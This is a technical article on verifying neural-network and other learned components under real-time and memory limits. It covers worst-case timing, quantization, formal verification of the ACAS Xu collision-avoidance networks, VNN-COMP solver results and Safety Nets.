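# Verifying Learned Components in Real-Time Systems with Limited Resources

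## Real-time limits and what a guarantee can cover

A real-time system is a computer system that must give correct answers by a set time. Anti-lock brakes and pacemakers depend on such systems. For decades engineers wrote the software for these systems by hand, but many now include a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It may be a neural network that advises a pilot which way to turn. It may also be a filter, which decides what the system lets through and what it blocks or discards. Particle physicists use filters to select which collisions to record, and software companies use them to screen the inputs and outputs of language models.

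Nobody can predict what a learned component will do on a new input just by reading its parameters. The system around it still has to act on its output within milliseconds or microseconds, on a chip of fixed size. Verification means establishing that the component does what the system needs. The deadline and the chip limit both what engineers can build and what they can check.

### Deadlines and averages

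A deadline is hard if a correct answer that comes late counts as a failure, and soft if lateness only lowers the quality of the service. One machine can have both. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) models a platform where periodic tasks with hard deadlines share several accelerator chips with client requests that have soft deadlines. The system may delay, cancel or reject a client's request when necessary to meet a hard deadline. The distinction is not always clear. Gardner (1999) describes safety-critical systems that may miss some deadlines as long as the miss rate stays below an application-specific threshold.

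Latency is the time from one input to its answer, and throughput is the number of answers per second. A processor that collects 100 images, works on them together for 50 ms and delivers all the results at once has a throughput of 2,000 images a second, but every image waits at least 50 ms for its answer, so the processor is useless to a controller with a 10 ms deadline. *Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases* (Stankovic, Son and Hansson, 1999) draws the general distinction that fast computing aims at a low average response time, while real-time computing has to meet the timing constraint of each transaction.

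A program's mean run time does not show whether every run meets its deadline. A mean of 5 ms could come from a program that always takes 5 ms, or from one that takes 4 ms ninety-nine times and 104 ms once. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) reports something close to the second case for an image classifier running on the ordinary processor cores of a small embedded computer, with 100 ms allowed per cycle. On an idle machine the mean was 14.5 ms. When other programs loaded the cores to 25%, the mean rose to 33.4 ms, a third of the limit, but the 99th percentile (the time that 99 runs in 100 stay within) rose to 111.4 ms, so at least about one run in a hundred missed the deadline. The classifier's outputs did not change, so no accuracy test would have caught the problem. These results cover one model on one device, and the 100 ms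 limit is only a representative figure.

Benchmark designers have moved towards measuring tail latency for this reason. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for driving hardware, scores safety-critical tasks on their 99.9th percentile latency. A higher percentile would need many more samples, and test runs would take weeks instead of about a day. But a component that runs every millisecond would exceed its 99.9th percentile latency about once a second. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that inference times varied by more than 100 ms for most of the driving networks it tested, and reports that engineers often set deadlines from the worst time they have observed. That time is not an upper bound, because a branch that the tests never took may be slower, as *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) points out.

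A hard deadline calls for the worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware for any permitted input. Analysts derive it from the compiled code and a model of the processor. Many features of modern hardware and software make this difficult. Gardner names caches and branch prediction, which chip designers added to improve average performance. Tests in *ANIRA* (2025) showed that three widely used libraries for running neural networks request memory during inference, and that one of them, LibTorch, also takes locks. Neither operation takes a predictable amount of time. Researchers also do not always require a bound. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) evaluates a learned monitor, a component that checks the rest of the system for problems, and accepts it if its *average* latency is below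 the controller's cycle time. That test is wrong for a hard deadline because individual runs can still take longer than the cycle time.

### Networks and trees

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give a network small enough to work by hand, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂:

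z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the inner values are 1, 1, 4 and 1, and the outputs are 4 and −9. If the network is a classifier, its answer is the class with the larger output, which here is class 1.

A decision tree computes its output through a series of comparisons chosen during training. The first might check whether the third input is below 0.7, and each result determines the next comparison, until the path ends in a leaf that holds the output. A tree of depth eight needs at most eight comparisons for any input, so its running time is easy to bound, and a person can read a small tree from top to bottom. Designers who want more accuracy add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, but a person then learns little from reading the trees.

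### A budget in cycles and bytes

A controller that must act once every millisecond, on a processor that runs at 100 MHz (100 million cycles a second), has 100,000 cycles per period. If the designers reserve half for reading sensors, the rest of the control program and margin, the model has 50,000. A neural network spends most of its time on multiply-adds, each of which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. At 2 cycles each, the model has time for 25,000 of them.

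A layer that connects n inputs to m units needs n × m multiply-adds. A network with 20 inputs, two inner layers of 128 units and 5 outputs therefore needs 2,560 + 16,384 + 640 = 19,584 multiply-adds, which is within the limit. A third inner layer of 128 units would bring the total to 35,968, which exceeds the limit.

The weak point of this calculation is the figure of 2 cycles per multiply-add, which is realistic for good code but does not hold for every layer. *CMSIS-NN* (2018), which presents a library of network routines for small Arm processors, reports 249 million operations a second at 216 MHz, or about 1.7 cycles per multiply-add if each counts as two operations. But *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) reports layer timings for the same library that range from about 1.5 to 14 cycles per multiply-add. On a 64 MHz chip, one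 layer with 295,000 multiply-adds took 66 ms, while another with twice as many took 40 ms. The slower layer had too few input channels for the library's fast instructions. At 14 cycles each, the 50,000 cycles in the example allow only about 3,500 multiply-adds. Lee, Choi and Park (2026) timed ten image classifiers in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices* and also concluded that the multiply-add count is a limited guide to running time. Such a budget can rule out a design early, but it cannot show that a design meets its deadline.

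Memory is a separate limit. A microcontroller, the small computer inside most appliances and vehicles, stores its program and the network's weights in flash storage and the network's intermediate results in working memory. The four boards that Zhang and colleagues tested had 1 MB of flash and between 128 and 384 KB of working memory, and a network for detecting people in images did not fit on the smallest board.

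The usual remedy is quantization, which means storing and computing a model's numbers with few bits. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rule, which is to divide the number by a scale, add an offset, round to the nearest integer, and clip the result to the range the bits can hold. With 8 bits that range is −128 to 127. If the scale is 0.02 and the offset is zero, a weight of 0.337 becomes 17, which stands for 0.34. A weight of 3.0 would become 150, so it is clipped to 127, which stands for 2.54. Eight-bit numbers take a quarter of the memory of the usual 32-bit ones, and the loss of accuracy is often small. In the *CMSIS-NN* test, accuracy was 80.3% before quantization and 79.9% after.

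*Deep Microcompression* (2026) combines quantization with pruning, the removal of parts of the network. This shrinks the weights from about 148 KB to 16 KB and lowers accuracy from 99.42% to 98.17%. The compressed network fits on a very small chip but takes 2.8 seconds to produce one answer there, so a model can meet the memory limit and still miss almost any control deadline. Accuracy figures also don't show which answers changed. The quantized network computes a different function from the original, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it.

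### Errors, and data that change

A filter makes a false positive error when it flags something harmless and a false negative error when it misses something harmful. Most filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When the target is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. If 100 files in a million are malicious, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms for at most 100 real finds.

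Such rates apply to data like the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur when snow covers the road markings, a technician replaces a camera, or an attacker studies the filter and writes files to get past it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system fails safely when the data shifts.

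### Why reading the weights does not help

Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight, but no weight expresses a requirement. In conventional safety-critical software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until each one can be linked to particular lines of code, and a reviewer can follow the links in both directions. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that requirements for applications that need a neural network typically cannot be broken down this way. An engineer can link a requirement to training data and to tests, but usually not to the elements of the model that meet it. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the evidence therefore covers individual examples but does not establish the general case.

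Code review can confirm that the program running a network is correct, but it does not show how the network will behave. The program is a handful of loops that multiply and add, and the same program can run a good network or a dangerous one. Coverage measures, which record how much of a program's logic the tests have exercised, have a similar weakness. A plain ReLU network has so little branching logic in its code that a few tests can exercise nearly all of it. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) lists coverage measures among the established checks that do not carry over to neural networks.

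Testing every combination of inputs would fully verify a component, and this is sometimes possible. A component with two 8-bit inputs has 65,536 combinations, and a laptop can test them all. Five 16-bit inputs have 2⁸⁰ combinations, which would take about 38 million years to test at a billion tests a second.

Randomness is mostly a separate issue. A network with fixed weights and fixed arithmetic returns the same output for the same input, as Swami's classifier did in all 30,000 of its runs on the ordinary cores. Even so, nobody can say what such a network will return for an input that hasn't been run. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes AI systems on a working-group page as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but this is true only of some, such as language models that pick their words by sampling.

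### Three questions about any claim

A claim to have verified a learned component means little unless it is clear which property the claim covers, over which inputs, and for which object.

The property needs a specification, a precise statement of what the component must do, such as "the commanded angle never exceeds 20 degrees". "The network is safe" is too vague to count. Engineers often can't state precisely the property they want most. Nobody can write down a formula for "this picture shows a pedestrian", which is why engineers train a network for the task. Proofs about image classifiers usually cover narrower properties, for example that no pixel change below a given size alters the label of one particular picture.

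A guarantee may cover every combination of input values within stated ranges, every image close to a given one, or only the examples in a test set. These inputs may represent only part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which designers intend the system to work. Under distribution shift, a proof over a stated set of inputs still holds as long as the new inputs stay inside the set, but a measured error rate can change even if they do.

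A guarantee may cover the trained model, the compiled code or the whole system. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the trained model from the one implemented on the aircraft's hardware, and works out how far the two may differ. Suppose the requirement allows an error of 1.0 and the trained model's largest error on the test data is 0.8. The implemented model may then deviate from the trained one by at most 0.2 on those data. If the trained model's largest error is already 1.0, the implementation must reproduce the trained model exactly.

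Blanco and colleagues prove that a whole system meets every hard deadline whatever its learned scheduler proposes, provided the WCET figures are correct. The scheduler proposes which computation runs where and when, and a conventional program checks each proposal before execution. If the check fails, the system uses its fallback, a simpler component that its designers trust, which in this case is a schedule computed in advance. The proof does not cover the scheduler's quality, and would hold even if every proposal failed the check. For proofs about a model alone, Zheng and colleagues stress that a proved property gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to a requirement of the system.

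### Proof, evidence and approval

"Certification" has two established meanings, which causes confusion. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the mathematical one. They state a property as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. A formal guarantee is a proof that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second. Their small network shows how a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so the hidden values z₃ and z₄ are at least zero. The output y₁ is therefore never negative and the output y₂ is never positive, so y₁ is at least as large as y₂ for every possible input.

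For larger networks, a program called a checker has to find the proof that a property holds. A checker is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if it always returns an answer given enough time. Checkers that approximate the network run faster but sometimes return no answer.

Statistical evidence is weaker but often easier to get. It can support a claim that the failure rate is below a given number, with a given confidence, for inputs from the same source as the samples. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also uses the term "certification" for this kind of evidence, which can be confusing.

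In the regulatory sense, certification ends in an authority's decision that a system may be used. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) explains that European aviation law makes certification the primary method for verifying compliance. "Regulatory approval" is the clearer name, because "certification" can also mean proving a theorem about a network, and a system can have either the approval or the theorem without the other.

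Current methods and guidance for approving learned components in aircraft cover only less critical functions. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, relies on links from requirements to code, which a neural network lacks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown that some learned components can fit the conventional process up to level C, the middle of five levels of criticality, but that the standard verification methods are not enough above it. Valot and colleagues report the same limit in the new guidance. The concept paper of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the draft standard ED-324 both cover functions whose failure would have minor or major consequences, but not the two more severe classes, hazardous and catastrophic. EUROCAE plans to publish ED-324 on 31 December 2026.

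## Proving properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. Its planned successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), and ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second). A wrong advisory can steer the aircraft into the one it should avoid. The neural networks that researchers trained for an early prototype of ACAS Xu have become one of the most popular test cases for neural-network verification.

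### From a table to 45 networks

Seven numbers describe an encounter between the ownship, which is the aircraft that carries the system, and another aircraft, the intruder. They are the distance between them, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

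The designers worked out the best advisory for each encounter in advance. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action in each state leads to possible next states with known probabilities and costs. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones, to score every advisory in every state, and stored the scores in a large lookup table.

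The table is too large for an aircraft's onboard computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* puts the raw output of the calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even the horizontal table, which keeps about one entry in 180, takes more than 2 GB, while the latest versions of one current flight management computer have 512 MB of memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the neural networks developed to replace the table. Researchers first trained a single network to reproduce the table's scores, then split it into 45 smaller ones to make each lookup faster. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs and returns a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the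 lowest score.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. The parameters are the weights plus one constant per unit:

- first hidden layer: 5 × 50 + 50 = 300
- five further hidden layers: 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) = 12,750
- output layer: 50 × 5 + 5 = 255

Each network has 13,305 parameters, which take about 53 KB at 4 bytes each. All 45 networks take about 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the size of the lookup table they replace. Limited memory made this design necessary. One answer needs 250 + 12,500 + 250 = 13,000 multiply-adds. At 2 cycles each on a 100 MHz processor, that takes about a quarter of a millisecond. The system needs only one answer a second, so the deadline had little influence on the design.

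The networks only approximate the table, and the next section covers how closely. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that such testing is not enough for a network, because a fault may lie between the tested points.

### A property as a box and a condition

For these networks, a property's input condition sets a range for each of the five inputs. Together the ranges form a five-dimensional box, and the output condition must hold for every point in it.

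Property 3 of those Katz and colleagues checked covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and its heading relative to the ownship's is at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite. The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

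A solver checks the property by searching for a counterexample, an input in the box for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it finds one, the property is false, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole box.

### Interval bounds and case splits

The simplest way to reason about a whole box is to compute a range for each unit, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite values. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. If the range for some other advisory is entirely below the range for "clear of conflict", property 3 holds.

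Interval bounds are sound, but often too wide to settle the question. Take the small network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 2. But y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. For y to equal 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic allows this because it bounds each term separately, even though both depend on the same x. A solver using only these bounds could not prove that y is at most 1.5, although the property is true.

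Splitting the range at zero tightens the bound. For x between 0 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. In the other half, the terms swap roles and y has the same bounds. The two halves cover every x, so these bounds hold for the whole range.

The split works because each ReLU has only two modes, active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once every ReLU's mode is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard linear programming can decide whether a counterexample exists. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), too many to check one by one.

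Tighter bounds can reduce the number of splits. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes a common set of such bounds. If the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output is at least 0, at least x, and at most u(x − l)/(u − l). These three lines form a triangle around the true function. In the small example, the upper limits are (x + 1)/2 for the first term and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Because both limits depend on x, the x terms cancel when they are added, which proves that y is at most 1 without any split. The triangle is still an approximation. At x = 0 it allows any y from 0 to 1, although the true value is 0, and in a deep network this slack accumulates from layer to layer.

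### SMT solvers, abstract interpretation and branch-and-bound

Verification tools differ mainly in how they combine bounds with splits.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. When each ReLU is encoded in the obvious way, as an either/or choice, the solver may have to go through all the combinations. Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers four hours for each of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks. Two of the solvers answered none of them, and the best answered three. Their own solver, Reluplex, answered each of the eight in 93 seconds or less.

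Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints, and delays splitting for as long as possible. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the input and one for the output, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the small network above, asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero. The output y is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5. Now y no longer equals the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so the algorithm raises the first of these to 0.5 as well. That ReLU's input is still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the algorithm raises the input to 0.5 too. Finally, it sets x to 0.5 to match. The second ReLU then receives −0.5 and correctly returns zero, so the algorithm has found a solution without splitting.

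On larger problems, Reluplex splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each variable. In the ACAS Xu tests, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the mode of all the others. When the solver finds a contradiction, it traces which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

Abstract interpretation pushes a shape containing all possible values through the network, one layer at a time, and checks whether the final shape overlaps the forbidden outputs, rather than searching for an input that produces one. The shape may be a box, as in interval bounds, or a more flexible one that records how the values depend on each other. Antal and colleagues use star sets, which describe a region by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far to go in each. Their exact method splits a star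 in two wherever a ReLU could be in either mode, so the number of stars can grow exponentially with the number of units. Their approximate method keeps a single star and encloses each ReLU in the triangle relaxation, which is faster but incomplete.

Branch-and-bound alternates between bounding and splitting. The tool first computes quick bounds for the whole problem. If these do not settle it, the tool splits the problem in two, either by fixing the mode of one ReLU or by halving the range of one input, and bounds each part again. It sets aside the parts it has proved and splits the rest further. For ReLU networks, this method is complete, given enough time. The bounding step is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can work on many parts at once, which is harder with Reluplex's step-by-step repairs.

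Few current tools belong to only one family. PyRAT, for example, uses abstract interpretation but also splits inputs and ReLUs, and NeuralSAT combines an SMT-style search with abstract bounds.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex. When a property applies to several networks, the table gives the total time for those on which the solver finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
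|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | holds for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 h |
| 2. Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 h |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 7.8 h |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 3.5 h |
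| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 h |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50 h |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | fails | 11 h |
| 9. Nearby intruder, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 28 h |
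| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 5.5 h |

In total, the solver settled 166 of 171 combinations of property and network in about ten days of computing. Verification happens before any flight, so two days for one proof is acceptable. But a proof covers only one set of weights, so engineers who retrain a network have to verify it again.

Two properties failed. The counterexample to property 8 was an encounter in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already pointed to this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues write that retraining will address it. The solver correctly found that property 2 failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the developers decided that this was acceptable, so the property did not describe the behavior they wanted. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear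 of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away.

The boxes also vary widely in size. In property 5, the intruder's relative heading spans only 0.005 radians, less than a third of a degree. Property 7 covers the full operating range of its network in all five inputs, and Reluplex timed out on it. In a separate series of tests, Katz and colleagues took five input points and asked whether the advisory stays the same when every input moves by at most δ. For one point, the proof time grew from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

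The algorithm is sound in theory, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation is not guaranteed to be sound because floating-point arithmetic introduces rounding errors.

### Why the problem is NP-complete, and what follows

Katz and colleagues also prove that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, for any ReLU network and any linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether some input satisfies them all. It is in NP because a proposed input can be checked quickly by running the network and testing the constraints. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can encode 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

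The encoding is short. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" is 1 − C. For a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, compute

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The results for all n clauses must add up to n. An input that meets this requirement is a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

The proof still has to rule out intermediate values, because network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input, with a very small ε, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not work, because x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 instead works, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it in that range, so the theorem still holds.

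No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A verifier that is fast on every network is therefore probably impossible. But the NP-completeness theorem is about the worst case as networks grow without limit, so it does not give a minimum time for any particular network or show that a network with 300 ReLUs is intractable.

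The ACAS Xu networks can also be expected to be easier to verify than the theorem suggests, because they have only five inputs. The theorem's hard cases have many, since the encoding needs one input for every variable in the 3-SAT problem. The 50 ReLUs in the first layer have 2⁵⁰ conceivable combinations of modes, about 10¹⁵, but at most 2,369,936 of these can occur. This is because each ReLU changes mode along a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries can cut a five-dimensional space into at most that many regions. Later layers cut these regions further, but the total stays far below 2³⁰⁰.

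A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute exactly the same function but are harder to verify.

### Where solvers stand in 2026

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which the organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

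The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the same ten properties but checks the first four on all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2026, the tools α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. The solved problems include property 7 and the four cases of property 1 on which Reluplex had timed out. Unlike Reluplex, all three tools used a graphics processor, so the gain is not due to better algorithms alone.

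SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of how much case splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds once, without splitting. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs.

Larger networks are still difficult to verify. The best tool solved 80% of the problems on a set of image classifiers with 3,072 inputs and millions of parameters. It solved 38 of 60 problems on another set of image classifiers, which the organisers had chosen to be hard.

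The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from NeuralSAT in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum, and one from α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, had no such answers and came second.

These counts can miss errors, because the organisers do not check the proofs. A reported proof counts unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, in which case the tool that reported the proof loses points. SobolBox, another entry, estimates the range of the outputs from samples, which its developer states cannot establish a proof. It still received credit for 115 "proved" ACAS Xu properties and no penalties. All 115 may well be true, but SobolBox did not prove them. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for solvers to output proofs that other programs can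 check. Until then, anyone who relies on a reported proof also relies on the solver being free of bugs.

### From one advisory to a whole flight

Proving all ten properties would not show that the aircraft avoid each other. In Property 3, for example, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they pass in less than a second. In that time even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 30 feet sideways. Researchers define a near mid-air collision for this system as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision is therefore certain whatever the network advises. Safety depends on whether the earlier advisories would have kept the aircraft out of this position, which the property does not cover.

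Proving that the aircraft will not collide requires a closed-loop analysis, which covers the aircraft's motion as well as the networks. Each advisory changes the path of the aircraft that receives it, and the resulting positions become the next inputs. The advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs a second later. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the reachable states at time t as all the states the system can be in at that time after starting from any permitted state. The system is safe over a period if no reachable state in that period is a collision.

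Researchers first obtained such proofs for HCAS and VCAS, simpler open-source networks modelled on early prototypes of the ACAS X family. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. The analysis of HCAS divides the possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, it bounds the network's outputs and lists every advisory the system could issue there. It then computes which cells the aircraft could reach one step later under each of those advisories, and marks them. It repeats this until it finds no new cells. If none of the marked cells contains a collision, the system is safe from every starting state considered.

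The method is sound because it only adds possibilities, and it can allow for sensor errors and slow pilots. But a marked collision cell may be a false alarm, since the aircraft may never reach it. The method also takes a lot of computation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, report that the HCAS proof took 227 hours of processor time and 74 million cells, even though the two aircraft flew at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that reachability analysis has also established closed-loop properties for VCAS.

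Bak and Tran set out to prove the safety of the original ACAS Xu networks for all speeds in their operating range. To simplify the task, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately. They also rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks. They call this quantization, but they don't round the numbers inside the network. Each network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so the analysis can run it on each relevant input without a solver.

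The analysis then works backwards from the collisions. Bak and Tran divided all near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to find which of those positions would have led them to issue the advisory in question. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier positions remain, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the earlier positions reach a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, there is a complete path from normal flight to a collision.

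Bak and Tran found such paths within a minute. When they replayed them on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In one case, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was already too late. In another, a fast intruder approached from behind while the ownship was already moving out of its way, and the system turned the ownship back into the intruder's path.

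Whether this makes the system unacceptable depends on the standard. No system can avoid every collision with a faster aircraft that manoeuvres to hit it, so developers usually compare the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well by that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the second case. Simulation is also poor at finding such collisions. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under their own idealised assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

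The system with rounded inputs has been proved safe when the ownship flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It no longer held at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and the original networks also produced a collision at 964 feet per second. Even at the higher speeds, the proof does not cover the original networks, so engineers would have to build the same rounding step into the aircraft to benefit from it.

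## Making the collision-avoidance logic exact: Safety Nets and decision diagrams

The ACAS Xu networks are small because they only approximate the lookup tables. Where a network and its table disagree, the aircraft receives advice that the designers did not compute. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. There are five tables, one for each previous advisory, and nine networks replace each table. The paper compares the first network for each table with the table itself. These five networks agreed with their tables 92% to 99% of the time when the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time when it was a turn.

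A single accuracy figure hides this gap, because most states need no turn. Suppose nine states in ten are "clear of conflict", and a network matches the table in 98% of those and 60% of the rest. Its overall agreement is still 94.2%. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that agreement also drops as the intruder gets closer. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict". Below 5,000 feet, only 15% are, and most of the others are strong turns. The scores the networks must learn also change abruptly there, from 0 to 15,000 over a short distance, and small networks fit such jumps badly.

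Some of these disagreements matter little. At very short distances the table's scores for different advisories are nearly equal, so a network that picks the second-best one scores almost as well. The percentages count such cases the same as turns in the wrong direction. Part of the gap may also come from comparing different versions of the system. The networks date from an early prototype, while Boniol and colleagues describe their tables as certified and cite the standard of December 2020.

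### Storing the network's mistakes

A Safety Net keeps the network and adds a store of corrections. Before flight, engineers compare the network's output with every entry in the table and copy the entries where the two disagree into the store. In flight, the system first looks up the current state in the store. If it finds an entry, it issues that advisory, and otherwise it runs the network. This corrects every known mistake, so a less accurate network needs a larger store but doesn't make the system's advisories less accurate.

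Comparing the two "everywhere" is difficult because distances and angles vary continuously, while the table has entries only at grid points. Damour and colleagues used the grid to divide the input space into boxes. They fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second, the intruder's at 414, and the time to loss of vertical separation at zero. That left 304,000 boxes over the three remaining dimensions of distance, direction and relative heading.

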